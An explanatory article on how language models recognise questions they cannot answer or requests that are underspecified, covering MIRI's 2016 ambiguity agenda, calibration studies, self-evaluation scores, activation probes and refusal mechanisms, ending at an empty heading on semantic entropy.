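# How language models recognize questions they cannot answer and requests that leave something out

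## The 2016 goal and the kinds of gap a system can flag

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use such models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Sometimes the model never learned the fact that a question asks for, or the request leaves out something that a good answer depends on. A careful person in either position would say "I don't know" or ask a question. Researchers use the word abstention for any response that withholds a definite answer or action, including a clarifying question that the system asks the user before it answers or acts. Getting a model to abstain when it should, and only then, has proved hard.

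The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, described a version of the problem in 2016, when the systems under discussion were mostly classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of labels. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed eight research problems, the first of which was "inductive ambiguity identification". Induction here means drawing a general rule from examples. An inductive ambiguity is a case whose correct label is undecided because several rules fit the training data but disagree about that case. The task is to build a system that detects such cases by itself and queries its user only when necessary. MIRI also had human values in mind. It argued that they are too complicated to write down as rules,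 so a machine will have to learn them from examples, and someone will have to know which cases the examples leave undecided.

### Tanks and cats

The agenda illustrates the problem with a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, and the researchers notice that every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. The network has learned to measure brightness. Both rules, "Soviet tank" and "bright picture", fit the training photographs perfectly, so the photographs give no basis for preferring the one the army intended. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that the photographs included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about it.

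The story is almost certainly not true. The agenda takes it from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, who call it a legend and tell a different version, in which the network has to distinguish woods with half-hidden tanks from the same woods without tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects many more versions. They differ on the decade, the country, whether the photos were taken from the air or the ground, and whether the network picked up on clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. No one has found a primary source. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-detecting network had only learned to separate bright pictures from dim ones. The tank research that best matches his memory, by Laveen Kanal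 and N. C. Randall, reports no such failure, and an earlier report from the same project notes that its image processing removed absolute brightness.

A footnote in the agenda gives a better example, though it also rests on a conversation. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told the MIRI group that his laboratory once prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and that a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. The general point does not depend on anecdotes. Dreyfus and Dreyfus observe that a network has so many adjustable parameters that even tens of thousands of correct examples do not determine their values. Two networks with different starting values can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones.

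Jessica Taylor used a more everyday example in a 2016 talk, published in writing as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In it, a cat detector is trained on pictures of only house cats and dogs, then shown a wild cat. People know from ordinary life that wild cats are cats, but the training set doesn't include that information. Even superhuman accuracy on pictures like those in the training set would not help. Taylor wanted the classifier to report that the case is ambiguous, so that a person could step in and also supply new examples of the kind that were missing.

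Yudkowsky distinguishes this goal from the more familiar task of finding the exact edge of a concept with as few questions as possible. Suppose the tank network has learned to classify by brightness and asks its user about pictures of intermediate brightness. The user sees meaningless grey fields and labels each one "not a tank". The network then counts only very sunny pictures as tanks, so it is now more precise about the wrong concept. It should have detected that more than one concept fits the examples. A person looking at the same photographs might ask, "Did you mean tanks, or sunny days?" Asking about a single picture of an American tank in sunshine would also work, because the two rules give it different labels.

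### Five requirements

The agenda's text contains five requirements for a solution, although Taylor and colleagues do not list them as such.

1. The system flags cases that its training data really leave undecided. A blurred or unusual picture does not qualify if every plausible rule gives it the same label.
2. It asks sparingly. A classifier that queried its user about every picture would never miss an ambiguity, and nobody would use it.
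3. It works when new cases differ from the training cases, a difference known as distribution shift. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning about the classifier and disguising their tanks as American ones, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. They fault most existing methods of choosing what to ask for assuming that new cases come from the same source as the old.
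4. After some period it makes "zero significant mistakes". The precedent they give is "Knows What It Knows" learning, a theoretical framework in which the learner may decline to answer. Conformal prediction, a technique that can promise a set of labels with the right one in it 95% of the time, does not go far enough for them, since even a single error could be highly undesirable.
5. It suspends its activities while it consults a human.

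The last of these hardly matters for a photo classifier, but it matters a great deal for a machine that acts. In MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the agenda, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguities notices that the answer to "Are cats food?" is unclear and pauses to ask someone. Another proposal in the agenda, "conservative concepts", would have the robot assume that cats are not food, because that is the safer error for a cook. *New paper* also acknowledges that ambiguity identification is "probably too mild a restriction on its own".

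The agenda also requires that solutions to all eight problems still hold for systems far more capable than those of 2016. A method does not count if it works only because the system has not discovered some fact or cannot come up with some strategy. This makes the second requirement harder to meet. A more capable learner can find more rules that fit the same photographs, and some odd rule will make nearly every new picture ambiguous. To ask sparingly, such a system needs a good sense of which rules a person could plausibly have meant.

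### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, rather than choosing from a fixed set of labels. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model gives "Charles" a high probability. The program adds "Charles" to the text and runs the model again, and "Darwin" is now the most likely token. The model produces a long answer by repeating this step, each time using all the text so far.

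The program usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, because always taking the most probable token makes the text dull and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. The network gives each candidate token a raw score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word illustration, the leading word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs, and how much they differ is some indication of how certain the model is.

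The probabilities come from training. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on human preferences between alternative responses, often by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nothing in this process has a separate mechanism for ignorance. The distribution always yields some next token, whether or not the training text contained the fact, and "I don't know" is one more string of words with its own probability.

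### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c. The confidence can be a number the model writes out or one computed from its probabilities, and the two may differ.

Computed confidence can be surprisingly good for base models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew many answers to each question, had a second model group those that meant the same ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. On four datasets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were reliably close to calibrated. The researchers suggest that this results from pretraining. If a model puts 70% on its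 favoured answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by moving some probability to other answers, so pretraining should make that correction. But the model can make it only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes that harder, and calibration did break down when models reasoned this way. It also broke down after the later stages of training, which reward something other than predicting text.

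How closely the stated confidence of widely used models matches their accuracy varies a good deal with the task. Three groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or a close relative in 2026. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that its average confidence in telling AI-generated portraits from real ones was within a tenth of a percentage point of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. There it stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance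 of settling. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%).

The same forecasts were still useful for ranking. When Khaitan and colleagues compared a random solved problem with a random unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher forecast 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Its overconfidence may be overstated, because it picked the problems by its own estimates, which tends to select overestimates. But calibration and ranking are separate properties. A system can flag doubtful cases using ranking alone if somebody has checked where to put the cut-off on similar cases, though that check no longer holds when the cases change. Better models are also not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that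 the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models did not always improve on older ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence alone does not show why a model is uncertain. Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds, epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data and remains even for a perfectly informed model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training produces a better forecast of heads than 50%. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that with language, a model may know the answer and still produce several different valid responses, because the question was ambiguous or the answer can be correctly worded in several ways.

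The division is less firm than it sounds. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that gives the label 1 with certainty and one that gives 0 with certainty. One school of thought measures epistemic uncertainty by how strongly the remaining models disagree, so it considers the learner's uncertainty maximal. Another counts the remaining models, so it considers the uncertainty close to minimal. The tank classifier is in the same position, because its two remaining rules classify a sunlit American tank in opposite ways. MIRI's problem makes sense only under the first measure, since the classifier has almost no epistemic uncertainty under the second.

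The distinction is even less clear in conversation. When a user's question is vague, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, since no further training would settle what the user meant. But if the model can ask, a single reply may settle it, which would make the uncertainty reducible. Kirchhof and colleagues follow an older argument from engineering that the label depends only on whether someone intends to reduce the uncertainty. They would keep the terms but ask people who use them to say exactly what they mean, and they propose treating underspecification by the user as a separate source of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the same separation for agents.

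### What can be left undecided

Training examples can leave a label undecided, as with the tanks. What the model has learned can leave a fact undecided. And a request can leave the user's intent undecided. In a classifier only the label was at issue, because its builders had fixed the task in advance. A general model has to work out the task from the request, and Kirchhof and colleagues write the consequence as a formula. For a finite list of possible tasks it reads

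P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) · P(t | x)

where x is the conversation so far, y is what comes next, and t runs over the tasks that the user might have in mind. Take the question "How dense is mercury?" A model can know that the metal has a density of about 13.5 grams per cubic centimetre and the planet about 5.4, so that P(y | t) is sharp for both readings. If the two readings are equally likely, its answers will still split down the middle. More training on physics changes nothing, because the missing information is in the user's head. Such gaps are common. In a set of real Google queries that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, 56% of the test questions were ambiguous in some way; the release date of the first Harry Potter film, for instance, depends on the country.

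Each kind of gap also needs a different remedy, so a system that detects only that it is unsure cannot choose the right one. If a label is undecided, the system needs another example from the person who knows the rule. If a fact is undecided, the system should look it up or admit that it doesn't know. Asking the user for the fact is usually pointless, because the user wanted to know it in the first place. If the user's intent is undecided, the system should ask a question.

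In *AbstentionBench*, a test of whether models abstain when they should, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) sort inputs without a straightforward answer into six scenarios, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The table adds a seventh for questions about facts that the particular model never learned.

| Kind of input | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown to anyone | What did the builders of Stonehenge call it? | Nothing available; say so |
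| Answer unknown to this model | Who taught chemistry at a certain village school in 1954? | A search, or the school's records |
| False premise | In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Pointing out that he won only one |
| Stale | Who is prime minister, when an election has followed the end of the training data? | Newer information |
| Subjective | Is Bach better than Mozart? | Saying that it depends on taste |
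| Missing context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg/kg, with no weight given? | The dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | How dense is mercury? | Asking which mercury |

In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a user has a prescription for prednisone and asks how much to give their dog. At 5 milligrams per kilogram, a 10-kilogram dog would get 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog 150. A model that assumes a typical weight without saying so will produce a definite number that may be wrong by a factor of three, even though its arithmetic is correct. The model lacks the dog's weight, not veterinary knowledge, and could well score high on a test of its factual confidence.

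The benchmark's scenarios understandably leave out the village school example. Models differ in whether they have learned who taught chemistry, so each would need its own answer key. One key works for every model in the dog example, because the question itself shows whether the weight is missing. The table also leaves out the tanks example, but the same problem arises when a user gives a model a few labelled examples instead of an instruction and leaves it to work out the rule.

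## Asking a model whether it knows the answer

You can't tell from a question about a village school's chemistry teacher whether a particular model knows the answer, but researchers can examine the model itself. They can ask it how sure it is, or look for signs of ignorance in the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Judging a proposed answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic devised two ways of asking that researchers still use, described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They worked with four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Except in one brief test, the models had only been pretrained, with no later training on human preferences.

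The researchers began with multiple-choice questions. The largest model was well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model only had to pick a letter. Without the list, a model can word the same answer as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", which splits the answer's probability among the wordings. Replacing the last option with "none of the above", the nearest thing to "I don't know" on such a test, reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, and even the largest model tended not to choose it. The models did better on true-or-false questions, so the researchers used that format to have the model judge its own answers. The result is a number called P(True), which takes three steps to compute.

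1. The model answers a question, with the program sampling at temperature 1.
2. The program puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

Kadavath and colleagues tried this on trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python functions and Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty worked examples, it became reasonably calibrated, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved much less. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its average answer, and this advantage grew with model size.

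Showing the model several of its own attempts at a question substantially improved its judgments of whether an answer was correct on all the short-answer tasks. The gain was smaller for maths problems and code, where each attempt is long. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The model is shown five of its attempts (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington) and then has to judge whether James Monroe is correct.

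### Predicting success before answering

P(True) needs an answer to judge. The other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know", and the model gives it on seeing only the question. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network for this purpose and trained it on the model's own record. For each trivia question they drew 30 answers and marked them. If 20 were right, the training data received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and ten with the label "I don't know". When a share s of the labels is "I know" and the output is p, the average penalty is

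−s · log p − (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = s. The output therefore learns to predict how often the model will get the question right. That is not quite the same as knowledge. Asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

Two scores summarise how well this worked. AUROC is the chance that a random question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than a random question it cannot, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between P(IK) and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. AUROC measures only ranking, while the Brier score also reflects calibration. The table gives both for the largest model, after training on trivia alone and after training on every task except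 the school maths problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

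P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia. On tasks outside its training it was mostly too low, and on Lambada it was so uniformly low that a constant 50% would have scored much better. The two scores diverged on arithmetic, where the trivia-trained output almost perfectly ranked the sums by whether the model could answer them but gave the wrong probabilities. Training on more tasks fixed the calibration on those tasks, but on the maths problems, which were new in both cases, it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. MIRI wanted flags that still work when new cases differ from the training cases, and by that standard P(IK) was only a partial success.

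The model did respond sensibly to evidence. It gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Its P(IK) rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the P(IK) training had used only questions without added context.

A low P(IK) might mean that the model doesn't know the answer, or just that the question is hard in general. To distinguish these, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on questions that only A got right and 40.8% on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it got right, but only by about six percentage points, so P(IK) probably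 reflected general difficulty to a large extent.

### Self-evaluation in newer models

*CALIBER* (2026) applies the same two questions to models that reason at length before they answer. The model states its confidence once before reasoning and once after. *CALIBER* treats the first number as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and trains it against the results of a group of attempts. It treats the second as the probability that this particular answer is right, and trains it against that one attempt.

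The early finding that self-evaluation improves with size has held up less well. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested four open-weight models, from a Ministral with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and one frontier model. It found no systematic relationship between a model's size and how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The study also had models choose the best of their own sampled answers and used the comparison as a confidence score. This picked accurate answers, but in five of six cases it gave the worst confidence ranking of all the self-evaluation methods. The ranking was better when the model judged the chosen answer separately, presumably because the best of several candidates can still be wrong.

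Self-evaluation does worst on questions that rest on a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, asking "can you correctly answer this question" separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.88 for one model and 0.81 for another, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. On CREPE, a set of Reddit questions of which about a quarter rest on a false assumption, P(IK) scored 0.54 to 0.66, and P(True) scored 0.54 to 0.58, close to chance.

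Even asking directly about the assumption did not help much. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84. When Wagner instead instructed a model to check the assumptions before answering, it disputed sound assumptions as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. A system like that would fail MIRI's requirement to ask sparingly, and users would soon ignore it.

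### Confidence stated as a number

Most users never see a model's token probabilities, and outside researchers can't see them for most commercial models. But anyone can ask a model to state how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. The percentage, however, is generated text like the rest of the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may be rhetoric the model has learned, and that users may trust a precise figure too much even when the model is well calibrated on average.

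*ConfidenceBench* used Brier scores, where lower is better, to grade the confidence percentages that models stated on four-option questions. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

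Some questions in the benchmark were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on these, but their guesses were right far more often than that. The figure looks more like a conventional way of writing "I don't know" than a measurement of how likely they were to be right. This error is harmless in most uses, but it supports the worry that the confidence a model states is rhetoric.

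A fair comparison between a model's stated percentages and its token probabilities, which *ConfidenceBench* did not measure, depends on how the model was trained. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models start with well-calibrated probabilities over their answers and that later training disturbs this calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tested one model trained on human preferences and found that its probabilities were far too extreme. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 95% into 76% when there are two options, largely fixed this on three different evaluations. The training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without scrambling it, though the researchers cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no single temperature can correct.

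Further training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate if it rewards well-founded confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised it for confident errors. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence, fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.166. Stating 36% confidence every time would also give a small gap, but a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model was stating lower confidence on the answers it got wrong.

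So token probabilities are the safer choice for a base model. For a model that has been through preference training, both token probabilities and stated percentages need to be checked on questions like those it will face before anyone relies on them. *ConfidenceBench* found that more reasoning improved GPT-5's stated percentages, up to a point. Its Brier score fell from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort. Reasoning had the opposite effect in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, but they measured how often sampled answers agreed, not the percentages the model stated.

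### Reading answerability from activations

Asking a model whether it knows the answer is unnecessary if that information is already inside the network. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Researchers record the activations for questions they have already labelled as known or unknown to the model, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong. Probes predicted these labels accurately. Their accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and stayed about the same from the middle of the network to the end.

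Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used an even simpler method on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The models read a passage and had to say whether it contained the answer to a question. A passage might mention that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, for example, and the question might ask what came after Early Gothic. The researchers averaged the activations over unanswerable questions and over answerable ones and subtracted:

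v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and position, and the result v is a direction in the space of activations. They computed a candidate for every layer and for several positions just before the reply, added each one to the model's activations, and kept the one that did most to make the model write "unanswerable". The system scores a new question by how far its activations point along v, and flags the question if the score exceeds a threshold.

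A conventional trained probe did slightly better than the direction on the dataset it was trained on. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions the probe caught fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The datasets differed mainly in their best threshold, so ranking again transferred better than calibration. Adding enough of the direction made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage didn't help.

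High probe scores can be misleading, though, because unanswerable questions are often worded differently from ordinary ones. On SelfAware, Wagner's probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a program that looked only at which words the question contained, without using a language model, reached 0.87. On the Reddit questions, where both kinds come from the same people, the word-based program fell to 0.59. Probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and directions computed by subtraction scored 0.74 to 0.78, which is still better than anything Wagner got by asking the models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a similar difference between types of question in six newer open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. Probes beat a word-based program by a wide margin on maths problems and on questions about a passage, but wording alone was enough to pick out questions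 that nobody can answer.

It is also unclear how much of what a probe detects is particular to its own model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) asked a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model 4,000 questions about little-known and well-known subjects. The models overlapped only moderately in which questions they could not answer. Yet a probe transferred from one model to another kept 89% to 96% of the advantage over chance that the second model's own probe had. Much of what probes detect may therefore be the difficulty of the question, as with P(IK). Directions used to change a model's behaviour transferred less well, with only 30% to 79% of the effect of the second model's own direction.

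### Familiar names and the default refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind such signals in Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got none.

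Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The feature for known names responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". In the smaller Gemma model, turning up the feature for unknown names made the chat version refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and refuse to answer about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Turning up the feature for known names led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

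These features also affect the recall of facts. Certain parts of the network, called attention heads, copy information about a name to the place where the model produces its answer. Turning up the feature for unknown names made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. When asked "Are you sure you know" a certain player or film, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features had a much weaker effect on these answers than on attention, shifting them only slightly. A model can thus have a usable signal that it doesn't know something and still answer poorly when asked whether it knows.

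In 2025 Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. The format of a user's question to an assistant was enough to activate them, so refusing appears to be the default. When the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, other features for known names and known answers switch the refusal off. To test this, Anthropic turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a sport apparently at random. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes produced an uncertain reply.

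The same mechanism can explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. It recognised his name, which weakly activated the features that suppress refusal, even though it did not know the answer. When Anthropic turned those features down far enough, the model declined to answer. This was a case study of a few prompts, and the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so other parts of the network must be involved.

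### Why the signal can lose

Recognising a name explains only one kind of question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining more generally, in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. Their questions had no known answer, or came with passages that lacked the information. Just before the model writes its first token, they compared the highest raw score among tokens that would start an answer with the highest among tokens that would start a reply such as "I don't know":

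Δ = (best score for answering) − (best score for abstaining)

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. In those cases Δ was typically smaller than for answerable questions, but the model answered anyway, much as some reasoning models recognize that a problem has no solution and then give one.

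To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached a dial to each attention head and each of the other processing blocks. They tuned the dials to make Δ higher on answerable questions and lower on unanswerable ones. One run also pushed all the dials open, and a separate run pushed them closed. The parts whose dials resisted the push mattered to the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2% of each network. Parts that promote answering tended to sit in earlier layers than parts that promote abstaining, and the margin is often too large to reverse by the time the later parts act.

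Strengthening the parts that promote abstaining, by up to three times, cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with these parts at a thousand times their normal strength, the models still gave many unsupported answers. Removing these parts made the models answer more, as expected. Removing the parts that promote answering also made the models answer more, which doesn't fit their name. The clearer effect was that Δ became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

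A small classifier that reads the contribution of each of these parts separately did better than any crude intervention. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. It also made better decisions than the models themselves on two datasets it had not seen in training. Its average AUROC was 0.86, against 0.76 for a similar classifier that read other parts chosen at random. But an existing detector that reads whole activations scored 0.84, so a builder who only wants better abstention can get most of the benefit without locating the circuit. The study also leaves out wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, which are the hardest case for self-evaluation.

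### Errors the model holds firmly

All these methods rely on the model to judge its own answers, so they can fail to distinguish a confident error from knowledge. The tank network would have confidently misclassified an American tank in sunshine, so checking its confidence would not have revealed the mistake.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors driven by an association with a name from guesses in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text. That association helps a model say correctly that Obama studied there, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born there. The researchers blocked information about the name from reaching the point where the model produces its answer, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger for an error than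 for the average correct answer, they counted the error as driven by an association with the name. They counted the other errors as guesses.

In the Llama model, existing detectors separated guesses from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors driven by association. The activations for these errors largely overlapped with those for true facts, and the researchers concluded that activations mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is true. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of guesses but only 33% of the errors driven by association. Such errors are uncommon for obscure subjects, but they made up about 30% of the model's errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers.

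Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A model can work through a proof or program line by line and find a mistake it made earlier, though it can't check a birthplace this way because there are no steps to go through. Kadavath and colleagues found that as models got larger, they improved faster at judging answers than at giving them. They also found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than their own, which suggests that a model's own errors are the ones it is most likely to accept.

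Showing the model its other attempts helps if those attempts disagree, and semantic entropy uses the same disagreement to measure uncertainty. But if all five attempts are the same wrong answer, "Chicago", the list only makes the model more confident. Training handles this problem better because it grades answers against an answer key instead of relying on the model's own judgment. P(IK) and the newer methods for stated confidence work this way. Training corrects the model most reliably on questions like those in the training data, and the 33% refusal rate suggests that even direct training has trouble with wrong answers the model gives consistently.

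Researchers can also use activations to correct what the model says. When Wagner used a probe to decide which questions should come with an instruction to check assumptions, the precision of the model's challenges to assumptions tripled. This works for false assumptions, where the activations contain information that the model doesn't report. It helps less where an error and a fact produce the same activations.

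The remaining evidence comes from outside the model. Other models are the easiest source, but they have read much of the same text and may share its errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, abstaining when several models disagreed gave an average AUROC of 0.67, below the 0.78 that each model's own margin achieved on the same questions. Documents are more promising, since the rodeo example shows that a model's estimate of its knowledge can rise when its prompt contains the answer, but their quality matters a great deal. When Kadavath and colleagues gave their model hints for maths problems, wrong hints raised P(IK) less than good ones did, but still raised it.

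## Comparing the meanings of several sampled answers

Researchers can look for gaps in a model's knowledge by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. A model that has learned who wrote *The Origin of Species* will name Darwin every time, but if it never learned who taught chemistry at a certain village school, it will probably give a different name on each run, because nothing in its training favours one name over the others. This method requires no answer key or access to the model's activations, so it works even with a commercial model that returns only text. The main difficulty is deciding when two answers are the same.

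### Why the probabilities of wordings mislead

Entropy is the standard measure of how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows that entropy calculated over wordings can overstate a model's uncertainty when different wordings mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris 90% of the probability. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers the entropy to 0.33.

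The problem gets worse with longer answers, since a sentence has far more paraphrases than a single word. Longer sentences also have lower probabilities, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, which has little theoretical justification.

### Semantic entropy

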